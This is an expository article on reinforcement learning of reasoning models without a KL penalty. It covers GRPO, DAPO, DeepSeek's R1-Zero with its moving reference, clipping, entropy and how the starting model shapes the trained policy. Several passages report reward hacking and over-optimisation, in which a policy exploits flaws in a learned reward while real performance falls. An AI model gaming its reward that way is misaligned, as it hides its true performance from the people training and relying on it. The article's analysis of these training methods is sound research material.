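# Reinforcement learning of reasoning models without a KL penalty toward the base model

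## Reinforcement learning of language models and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. From 2017 onward, researchers began to add a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty to the objective. This term uses the KL divergence to measure how far the model's behaviour has moved from that of the starting model, and lowers the objective as that distance grows. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, and since 2025 many recipes for training them shrink the penalty or leave it out.

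### From pretraining to a policy

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows the result with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which went through several more stages of training, answers in two sentences. One of those stages is instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to example questions.

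The base model of a reinforcement learning run is the model the run starts from. It may be purely pretrained or already instruction fine-tuned. Much of the literature reserves the term for purely pretrained models, so it helps to check which meaning a given paper uses.

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the language model a policy, π. For a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The basic update multiplies the direction in weight space that makes a sampled response more likely by a score for how good that response was. A positive score raises the response's probability, and a negative score lowers it.

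The policy itself generates the responses in that update, which is called on-policy sampling. In instruction fine-tuning, by contrast, the model imitates text from outside, which can be something it would never have written. A response that the policy never produces gets no score, so the update doesn't directly change its probability. Its probability can still change indirectly, because the same weights determine the probabilities of all responses and because probability taken from one response has to go to others. In practice, the samples often come from a version of the policy that is a few updates old, so most systems are, as Lambert puts it, slightly off-policy.

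### KL divergence

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under P and its probability under Q. Then average those logarithms, weighting each one by the outcome's probability under P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a base model gets an arithmetic problem right with probability 0.2 and wrong with probability 0.8, and training changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the trained policy from the base model is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.4 × log 0.5, or about 0.38. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.33. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners still talk of "KL distance".

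The KL penalty uses KL(policy ‖ reference), which the literature calls reverse KL. If the base model gets the sum right one time in five, a policy that always gets it right has a divergence of log(1/0.2), or about 1.6. If the base model gets it right one time in a million, the divergence is about 13.8, and if it never does, the divergence is infinite. A policy that drops half of the base model's probability and keeps the other half in its old proportions has a divergence of only log 2, or about 0.7. The penalty is therefore largest when the policy favors responses that the base model would almost never have given.

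Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. Training code instead estimates it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging each one's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under a frozen copy of the reference model.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

With the penalty in place, training tries to maximise

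J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, E[r(y)] is the average reward over responses sampled from the policy π, and π₀ is the reference model, which in the simplest case is the base model. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily drift from the reference is penalized relative to reward. A large β holds the policy close to the reference, a small β lets it move further away, and β = 0 removes the penalty.

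Among all possible distributions, exactly one maximises this objective:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned this formula in 2019 without deriving it; Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, supplied a proof that takes a few lines. Write out the divergence of any policy π from π⋆. It comes to KL(π‖π₀) − E[r]/β + log Z. Multiply by β and rearrange, and the objective becomes

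J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π⋆)

Z does not depend on the policy, so J is highest where the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π⋆.

In the earlier arithmetic problem, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The base model's odds of being right are 1 to 4, and the optimal policy multiplies those odds by exp(1/β). This policy is therefore right about 40 per cent of the time when β is 1, about 65 per cent when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9 per cent when β is 0.1.

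Two properties of the formula matter for reasoning models. First, the optimal policy preserves the base model's probability ratio between any two responses that earn the same reward. If π₀ wrote one correct solution a hundred times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. With β at zero, reward alone does not determine that ratio. Second, a response with zero probability under π₀ keeps zero probability, however large its reward, because the formula multiplies the reward factor by the response's probability under π₀. Exact zeros rarely arise in practice, since language models give every token some tiny probability. The formula also describes the target of training, and a real run with finite steps may stop well short of it.

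### Why training on human preferences used the penalty

The penalty became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to score highly on the reward model. The scores only approximate what people want, so if the language model is optimised too hard for them, they keep rising while the responses get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

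Lambert reproduces an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that shows the effect. They split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained a language model against only one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Lambert lists signs that a run has gone wrong, including repeated text, masses of special characters, switches between languages, and readable mathematical reasoning that reaches a wildly wrong answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, likewise describes the KL penalty as the standard remedy for over-optimisation of a reward model.

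The other worry was that the model would stop producing coherent text. Korbak and colleagues, in the paper with the proof, describe how a model trained only to avoid toxic text can degenerate into producing one nonsensical but harmless sequence. They trace the KL penalty to work by Jaques and colleagues from 2017 on, which borrowed the idea from control theory. After scores on public language benchmarks dropped, OpenAI's InstructGPT team mixed ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning objective as a further safeguard.

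Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that a better reward model would not prevent this collapse, because the expected reward is highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring sequence, or on the few that tie for best. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible sequence. They cite loss of fluency or diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation as evidence that the collapse happens in practice.

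They proposed reading the optimum π⋆ as an instance of Bayes' rule, in which the reference model π₀ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π⋆ is the posterior. Training with the penalty then amounts to approximating that posterior. They also argued that the benefit comes from the divergence rather than from reinforcement learning, since reward maximisation without the KL term degenerates, while a method that minimises a related divergence without reinforcement learning gives comparable results.

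The paper calls its proposal preliminary. It states that the proposal offers little help in choosing β and does not explain why reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, a regularity that Bai and colleagues had found. A footnote acknowledges that for some tasks one might care only about the single best output for a given prompt, which now looks like the weak point of the proposal. It argues that a full distribution still helps, because it lets a user measure the model's uncertainty and because a vote over many sampled answers often beats the most likely one. Losing variety matters much less for a mathematics problem with one right answer than for a chatbot or a story writer.

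### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. For the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" the program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs unit tests. The Tülu 3 team coined the name in 2024. Lambert, a team member, recalls that they first planned to say "ground truth" instead of "verifiable", but changed their minds because a programming task can have many correct solutions. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully with the method at scale.

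Competition mathematics suits this kind of reward well. Papers on reasoning models routinely report scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it without judgement.

A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, and Lambert treats over-optimisation as largely absent from mathematics and code. This claim is safer for mathematics, because a test suite for code covers only the cases its writers thought of. In both domains the reward usually depends only on the final result, so two chains of thought that end in the same correct number earn the same reward, even if they are in different languages or one is much harder to read.

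### GRPO, step by step

Many recipes for training reasoning models build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs an additional large model to estimate the expected score of a response. GRPO instead compares each response with other responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need that model. One round works as follows.

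1. The current policy writes a group of responses to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; take 8 here for easy arithmetic.
2. The reward model or checker scores each one. Say two are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward (0.25) from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation (about 0.43). Each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73, each wrong one about −0.58, and every token in a response takes that response's advantage.
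4. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the policy now in training and its probability under the policy that wrote the group. It multiplies the advantage by ρ, but clips the ratio so that the gain levels off once ρ leaves a narrow band around 1.
5. It subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model.

For one token with advantage A, the quantity to maximise is

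min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where ε, often 0.2, sets the width of the band and π_ref is the reference model. Averaging over tokens and responses gives the full objective.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a rare success more weight than a common one. If only one response in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) avoids this case by requiring at least one correct and one incorrect response in every group.

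The first GRPO run followed the older style of training. It started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, an already fine-tuned model, scored responses with a learned reward model, and set β to 0.04. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, this value of β cannot be substituted directly into the formula for π⋆. The same objective appears in later papers both with the KL term, as in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) for a model that plays Go, and without it, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

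### Clipping and the KL penalty

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they compare it with different models. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch of responses. With ε at 0.2, the reward stops pushing up the probability of a token in a correct answer once that probability has grown by 20 per cent. The comparison resets with the next batch, so the probability can grow by another 20 per cent. Twenty such rounds would multiply it by about 38, enough to raise it from 2 per cent to 77 per cent. Clipping therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model. If that model stays fixed, the penalty keeps growing as the policy moves away from it, over however many rounds.

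Clipping can also have no effect. Lambert points out that until the first update, the policy is identical to the version that generated the batch, so ρ equals 1. If the recipe takes only one gradient step per batch, as many do, no ratio reaches the clipping threshold. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per round of sampling, which by this reasoning left the KL term as the only effective restraint in its objective. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, takes 16 steps per batch, and Tülu 3 used four for its smaller models and one for the largest, to keep training stable. If a recipe takes one step per batch and sets β to zero, neither clipping nor the KL penalty restrains the policy, and how far it moves depends on other factors, such as the learning rate and the length of the run.

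### Policy entropy

Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y), measures how spread out a distribution is. A policy that is right with probability 0.2 and wrong with probability 0.8 has an entropy of about 0.50, an even split has 0.69, and a policy that gives one answer 99 per cent of the time has about 0.06. For language models, researchers usually compute entropy over the choice of next token and average it along the response.

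The KL penalty acts on entropy directly. Expanding the logarithm in its definition gives

−β · KL(π‖π₀) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π₀(y)]

The first term on the right rewards the policy for staying varied, and the second rewards it for writing text that the reference model finds likely. Removing the penalty removes both incentives. GRPO also needs varied responses for its updates. When entropy falls close to zero, the eight responses in a group become nearly identical and tend to be all correct or all incorrect, so the advantages go to zero.

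## How recent reasoning recipes drop, shrink or move the KL penalty

People describe several different recipes as reinforcement learning "without KL", though only some of them leave the penalty out. Four arrangements go by that description:

- The recipe keeps a penalty toward a fixed base model but makes β very small.
- It keeps the penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty measures recent drift and not total drift.
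- It has no KL term.
- It penalises only distance from the policy that generated the current batch, and so never compares the policy with the base model.

A run can combine them. The best-known reward-driven run, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, had a small coefficient and a moving reference.

### R1-Zero and its moving reference

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in a required format. The abstract of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls this "pure reinforcement learning" because DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers. The objective still contained a KL term, with β at 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

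DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of its 10,400-step run. After step 400, the KL penalty therefore no longer compared the policy with DeepSeek-V3-Base.

DeepSeek also applied the recipe to a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, to produce R1-Zero-Qwen-32B. The supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists the same KL coefficient and 400-step interval for that run. DeepSeek kept both settings in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which began after the company fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of example chains of thought.

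DeepSeek explains in the supplement why the reference moves. A reasoning run can take thousands of steps, and the policy can end far from where it began, so having the reference follow the policy is a compromise between exploration and stable training.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how much a moving reference loosens the penalty. Suppose training reaches the optimum in each stretch before the reference changes. The first stretch ends at π₁, which is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). The second stretch takes π₁ as its reference and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After n stretches the policy is

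πₙ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( n · r(y)/β )

This is the optimum of a single run with a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/n. In the earlier arithmetic problem, with β at 1, the policy goes from 20 per cent right to 40 per cent after the first stretch, 65 per cent after the second and more than 99.9 per cent after ten. A moving reference therefore limits how far the policy moves in each stretch but not in total. Real runs can also depart from the formula by chance. If the policy drifts toward one of two equally correct styles, the next reference includes that drift, and the penalty stops pulling against it.

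The effect of β also depends on where the KL term enters the calculation. In PPO, practitioners usually subtract the KL estimate for each token from the reward, so the total penalty grows with the length of the response. With β at 0.001 and an average drift of 0.1 per token, the penalty is 0.1 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 1 for a response of 10,000 tokens, which cancels the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek warns in the supplement that this can discourage long responses, which reasoning models need. GRPO compares the rewards within the group first and then subtracts the KL term from the objective separately, so a long response does not score worse than a short one merely because it has more tokens.

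### Recipes with no KL term

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, did the most to spread the removal of the KL penalty. Its team trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Human-preference training aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns long reasoning can move a long way, so the team judged the penalty unnecessary and left it out.

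DAPO's model, trained without the KL penalty, scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, against 47 per cent for R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, and needed half as many training steps. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap is about one problem. The comparison shows that a run without the penalty can do at least as well as a run with a weak one. It cannot isolate the penalty's effect because, although the two runs share a starting model, DAPO also changed the clipping, the treatment of long responses, the way it fills each batch and the training data.

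The team's own ablation, which adds techniques one at a time, does not isolate the effect of the KL term either, because no step adds or removes it. Plain GRPO scored 30. The score rose to 36 when the team excluded truncated responses from the update, to 38 with a higher upper clipping bound, and to 41 with a graded penalty for responses near the length limit. It reached 42 when they averaged the loss over all tokens instead of response by response, and 50 when they kept only questions that the policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

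Mistral also dropped the KL penalty when training its first reasoning models, described in *Magistral* (2025). Mistral explained that the policy diverges substantially from its starting point even with the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference model to compute the penalty takes more compute than it is worth. It trained Magistral Medium with reinforcement learning alone, starting from Mistral Medium 3, which could already follow instructions and call functions.

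DeepSeek, ByteDance and Mistral all start from the observation that a reasoning policy ends up far from its base model. DeepSeek responded by moving the reference model, while ByteDance and Mistral removed the KL penalty. The observation doesn't show which change is better, because the penalty is meant to limit that distance. Mistral's observation is more informative than ByteDance's because it describes what happens with the penalty in place, but it applies only to penalties about as weak as those already tried.

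### Settings in other research recipes

Other researchers have not agreed on how to treat the KL penalty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applies DeepSeek's recipe to various open base models without prior fine-tuning, keeps the penalty. *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small models that first learn from long example chains of thought, sets the penalty's coefficient β to 0.0001.

Papers from 2026 are still split on whether to keep the KL penalty. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* sets the KL coefficient β to 0.001, the same value as R1-Zero. *DeepTool*, which trains models to call tools while they reason, sets β to zero and starts from a model already trained on reasoning examples. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword*, which studies models that use a search engine, also sets β to zero, citing DAPO's argument for doing so.

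Two further papers use a penalty toward the previous policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy from a recent iteration as the reference and replaces it with a newer one after a set number of updates, or sooner if the measured divergence passes a threshold. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) adds this type of penalty to its GRPO baseline runs.

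Like clipping, a penalty toward the policy that generated the batch has no effect on the first update. The two policies are still identical at that point, so the divergence and its gradient are zero. The penalty affects training only when the recipe takes more than one step on the same batch.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reference model | Starting model | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | Starting model | DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, already fine-tuned | Prevents over-optimisation of a reward model |
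| R1-Zero | 0.001 | Latest policy, every 400 steps | DeepSeek-V3-Base, purely pretrained | Balances exploration and stability |
| R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 0.001 | Latest policy, every 400 steps | Qwen2.5-32B, purely pretrained | Balances exploration and stability |
| R1, first reinforcement learning stage | 0.001 | Latest policy, every 400 steps | DeepSeek-V3-Base, fine-tuned on reasoning examples | Balances exploration and stability |
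| *DAPO* | No term | None | Qwen2.5-32B, purely pretrained | Long reasoning moves the policy far from its start |
| *Magistral* Medium | No term | None | Mistral Medium 3, already fine-tuned | Policy diverges regardless; the reference copy costs compute |
| *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* | 0 | None | Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Follows DAPO |
| Kaddour's GRPO baseline | 0.04 | Policy that generated the batch | Small models with random weights | Steadies repeated updates on one batch |

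### Whether verifiable rewards make the penalty unnecessary

The strongest reason to drop the penalty is that a program comparing final answers gives a policy less to exploit than a learned reward model does. DAPO uses a rule-based reward for this reason.

DeepSeek's experience with R1 supports the distinction. The second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps and mixed checkable problems with general prompts scored by reward models. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward. In one such run, plotted in the *Nature* supplement, the reward climbs over about 700 steps while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. The second stage kept most of the settings of the first. If those included the KL settings, a coefficient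 of 0.001 with a moving reference was too weak to prevent over-optimisation, and DeepSeek had to limit training on the preference-based rewards instead.

*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* reports that adding a KL penalty to Search-R1, an earlier recipe for training models that search, did not prevent training from collapsing, possibly because the collapse had another cause. This result fits the argument that the penalty does little for reasoning models, but it shows only that the penalty was not enough to prevent one kind of failure.

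In Kaddour's experiments, by contrast, GRPO did better with a KL penalty. He trained very small transformers, with two layers and random starting weights, to reverse strings made from two distinct symbols. As in RLVR, the model earned a reward only if the final result, here the whole string, was correct. He ran GRPO with and without the penalty, using 20 random seeds for each setting. For strings of seven symbols, the final error was 14.5 per cent with the penalty and 66.6 per cent without it. For eight symbols, it was 27.6 and 92.5 per cent. For nine and ten symbols, it was 30.0 and 50.4 per cent with the penalty, and above 95 per cent without it.

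Both versions of GRPO clipped the probability ratio, so clipping alone was not enough for GRPO here. PPO, which had clipping but no KL term, had an error of 12.0 per cent at seven symbols, slightly better than GRPO with the penalty, but 90.6 per cent at nine symbols.

The setting explains much of the effect. A model with random weights writes the correct seven-symbol string about once in 128 attempts, so only about 6 per cent of groups of eight contain a success. GRPO gives a single success in a group a large advantage, and Kaddour's runs made four passes over each batch. A few groups can therefore change the policy a lot, and the penalty keeps it close to the version that produced the samples.

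The KL term also affects groups with no successful attempts. Their advantages are all zero, so they contribute nothing to the reward part of the objective, but on later passes the KL term still pulls the policy back on those prompts. In a version of the task with eight symbols and 32 attempts per prompt, GRPO's error rose from 6.3 to 29.7 per cent when Kaddour excluded groups with identical rewards from the loss.

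Reasoning recipes avoid this situation by filtering the training questions. Mistral started with about 700,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000 after removing those its models never solved and those they solved too easily. DAPO and Magistral also discard groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong. Every remaining group gives the pretrained model a useful signal, which may be why these recipes work without the KL penalty that Kaddour's models needed.

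His result also concerns a different penalty from the one DAPO removed. His models had no pretrained starting point, and the penalty kept them close to the policy that had just generated the batch. The result is evidence for limiting each round of updates when reward is rare and the recipe reuses its samples, but it doesn't settle whether a reasoning model should stay close to its base model.

The small scale also makes the sizes of these effects unreliable. When Kaddour varied the number of passes over each batch, GRPO's error was 4.3 per cent with one pass, 37.6 with two, 6.3 with four and 1.1 with sixteen. In his tests on language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, he added a penalty of 0.001 to both methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Those tests compared the two methods and did not measure the effect of the penalty.

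### A direct comparison on a pretrained model

The clearest test of β = 0 on a pretrained model comes from *GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as input, to find the element on a screenshot that matches a description. A program checks whether the predicted point falls inside the right box. The model scored 72.6 per cent on the ScreenSpot benchmark before this training.

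They trained it for 500 steps with GRPO and changed only β, the weight of the KL penalty toward the original model. Accuracy reached 83.4 per cent with β at 0.04, the *DeepSeekMath* value, 84.7 per cent with β at zero, and 85.6 per cent with β at 0.0001. All three settings gave most of the gain.

These results offer some support for the argument that the penalty harms exploration, since the strongest penalty did worst, but less support for removing the penalty altogether. The differences are also small compared with the effect of other settings. For example, raising the number of responses per group from six to eight in a later version of the recipe cut accuracy from 87.4 to 83.9 per cent.

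Kang and colleagues then made the penalty depend on the reward. Their "adversarial KL factor" multiplies β by the response's reward as a fraction of the maximum, so the best-rewarded responses get the largest penalty weight. They reason that these responses carry the highest risk of over-optimisation, but that the ordinary penalty may be low for them if the original model already gave them a high probability. With β at 0.0001, accuracy rose from 85.6 to 87.4 per cent.

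With the same factor and β at 0.000001, accuracy fell to 77.5 per cent. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty had become too weak. But a penalty that small is close to none, and the run with no penalty scored 84.7 per cent. A seven-point gap between nearly identical objectives suggests that the runs vary a good deal for other reasons, and the one-point advantage of β = 0.0001 over zero is well within that variation.

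The task also differs from long mathematical reasoning because the answer is a pair of coordinates. The team trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights and so restricts how much the model can change. A coefficient that works well over 500 steps of this training may not suit a run of 10,000 steps with chains of thought thousands of tokens long.

### Cost and the estimation of the KL term

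Mistral's objection to the compute the penalty requires applies most directly when the reference model differs from the policy, because the training system must then run the reference on every sampled response. The system doesn't have to keep both models in GPU memory throughout, though. DeepSeek's system loads the reference model in a separate stage, runs it once over the new responses, and moves it out of GPU memory before the weight updates begin. The extra run still takes compute and the loading takes time, which Mistral judged too much for what the penalty achieved.

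A penalty toward the policy that generated the responses needs less graphics memory. Zhang and colleagues point out that the system can store that policy's probabilities when it samples, so only the model in training has to be in graphics memory during the updates. In exchange, the penalty no longer compares the model with the base model, whose probabilities for new responses can't be stored in advance.

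Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the way GRPO estimates the penalty. For each sampled token, GRPO takes the ratio q of the token's probability under the reference to its probability under the policy, and computes

q − log q − 1

This quantity is never negative. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the formula gives about 0.19. With the two probabilities swapped, it gives about 0.31. The plain log ratio would be +0.69 in the first case and −0.69 in the second. If the tokens come from the current policy, q averages to 1, so the extra terms cancel and the estimate equals the KL divergence on average. It is also less noisy than the plain log ratio.

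The tokens in a GRPO batch, however, come from a slightly older policy. The KL estimate should therefore weight each token by ρ, the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the older policy. GRPO includes ρ in the reward part of its objective but omits it from the KL part. At the first update on a batch, ρ equals 1, so the estimate is still correct on average, but its gradient is already wrong. Because ρ depends on the probability being trained, omitting it removes part of the gradient. What remains at the first update is, on average, the gradient of forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), instead of the reverse KL in the objective. From the second update on, the samples are also out of date. R1-Zero's recipe took 16 updates per round of sampling, so this second error affected 15 of them. DeepSeek's supplement describes the estimator as unbiased, which is true only of its value at the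 first update.

Most tests of the KL penalty in GRPO used the uncorrected form, which makes the penalty harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues built a family of methods with the corrected weighting, a moving reference and several of DAPO's techniques. They trained models on DAPO's mathematics problems, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. After 400 steps, plain GRPO scored 37.5 per cent on AIME 2024, DAPO scored 54.4 per cent, and the best variant with a KL penalty scored 59.4 per cent.

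The results do not establish that the penalty produced the gain, because the loss function and other details also changed. The variant with forward KL scored 59.4 per cent, while an otherwise similar variant with reverse KL scored 45.4 per cent, well below DAPO with no penalty. On AIME 2025, the reverse KL variant scored higher than the forward KL variant.

### What restrains the policy without a penalty

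Recipes that drop the KL term still limit the policy in other ways, most commonly by clipping. DAPO kept the lower clipping bound at 0.2 but raised the upper one to 0.28, because entropy had collapsed in early runs with plain PPO and GRPO, and the responses in some groups had become nearly identical. The team traced part of the problem to the upper bound. With a bound of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token already at 0.9 isn't limited by the bound at all. A looser bound gives rare tokens more room to grow, and entropy stayed higher after the change. It also lets the policy move faster. A probability that takes 20 rounds to grow from 2 per cent to about 77 per cent at a bound of 0.2 takes about 15 at 0.28.

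Mistral adopted the same idea and adjusted the upper bound between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy steady. It also found that a line in the prompt inviting casual responses of any length raised entropy. The KL penalty rewards entropy, so recipes that remove it need another way to keep responses varied.

Clipping was much weaker in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, where DeepSeek set the clip ratio ε to 10. This clips the probability ratio to between −9 and 11, but the lower limit never applies because the ratio cannot be negative. A token in a correct response can therefore become 11 times as likely before the objective stops increasing. DeepSeek found that smaller values of ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while larger ones risked instability. That run kept a weak KL term. *DeepTool* writes its loss for a single update per batch, where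 clipping has no effect, and also sets the KL coefficient β to zero.

Without a KL penalty, limiting the policy's drift depends more on the learning rate and the length of the run. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, and DAPO used 0.000001. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* used 0.0000005 and ran for 205 to 410 steps. A policy has little time to drift in 205 small steps, so success without a penalty there is weak evidence that a run fifty times as long would succeed. Stopping early can therefore partly replace the penalty. When Kang and colleagues updated all the weights of their language model instead of the small added set, training was unstable until they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its former value.

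Some recipes also limit the model through the reward. DAPO and Magistral reduce the reward for responses that approach the maximum length, and Magistral gives no reward to a response that breaks the required format. R1 and Magistral also reward consistent use of one language. Each of these rules targets one feature chosen in advance, whereas a KL penalty toward the base model discourages any change in the text, including unanticipated ones.

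## What the starting point decides when only reward is optimised

With no KL penalty and a checker that rewards only correct answers, every policy that always answers correctly gets the maximum reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that this holds however the policy divides its probability among correct solutions. A policy that always writes the same correct solution, one that spreads its probability evenly over all correct solutions, and any mixture of the two have the same objective value, and the gradient is zero at each of them. Which of these policies a run ends at therefore depends on the starting policy and the updates.

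Suppose that, for a given prompt, the base model writes a correct solution in clean English with probability 0.20, a correct solution that mixes languages with probability 0.01, and a wrong solution with probability 0.79. Both kinds of correct solution earn a reward of 1, so the reward gives no reason to change the initial 20-to-1 ratio of clean English to mixed languages.

### Multiplicative updates

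The easiest case to solve has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible response. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Suppose training uses the natural policy gradient, which corrects the ordinary gradient so that the size of a step refers to how much the policy's probabilities change and not to how much its parameters change. A lemma in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) covers this case. Each step of size η multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

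π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · (r(y) − r̄_t) )

Here r̄_t is the policy's average reward at step t. It is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. After t steps, the factors combine into

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( ηt · r(y) )

A run with no KL penalty that stops after t steps ends at exactly the policy that optimises the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/(ηt).

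In the example, ηt = 5 multiplies the weight of both correct responses by e⁵, or about 148. After rescaling, clean English has probability 0.929, mixing 0.046 and wrong answers 0.025. Accuracy rises from 21 to 97.5 per cent, but clean English is still 20 times as likely as mixing.

With more steps, the policy converges to 95.2 per cent clean English and 4.8 per cent mixing. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a general version of this result in continuous time. At every time t, the policy maximises reward minus 1/t times its divergence from the starting policy. In the limit, it is the policy closest to the start among those that earn the maximum reward. For the three responses, the 20:1 split has a divergence of 1.56 from the base model, an even split has 2.41, and a policy that always mixes has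 4.61. The base model therefore determines which of these policies training reaches, although it does not appear in the objective.

Earlier work on this kind of tie-breaking either bounded the distance between the trained policy and its limit without identifying the limit, or used an explicit penalty and gradually weakened it. Müller and Cayci needed no penalty, but they assumed exact gradients and a starting policy that gives every option some probability.

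### Stopping early in place of a penalty

The equivalence matters more when the two correct responses earn slightly different rewards. Suppose mixing earns 1.0 and clean English 0.9, perhaps because the reward includes a small bonus for short answers and mixed text is shorter. The ratio of clean English to mixing is then 20 · exp(−0.1 · ηt), which falls to 1 when ηt reaches about 30.

| ηt | Equivalent β | Equal rewards: clean | Equal rewards: mixed | Mixing earns more: clean | Mixing earns more: mixed |
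|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Base model | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.020 | 0.376 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.929 | 0.046 | 0.888 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.880 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

By ηt = 10 nearly every answer is right, so the accuracy curve stays flat afterwards, even though the language of the answers changes almost completely.

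A fixed β above about 0.033 would prevent language mixing from overtaking clean English, however long the run lasted. Without a penalty, mixing would overtake clean English unless the run stopped in time. With a moving reference and β at 0.1, mixing would catch up by the end of the third interval between reference updates.

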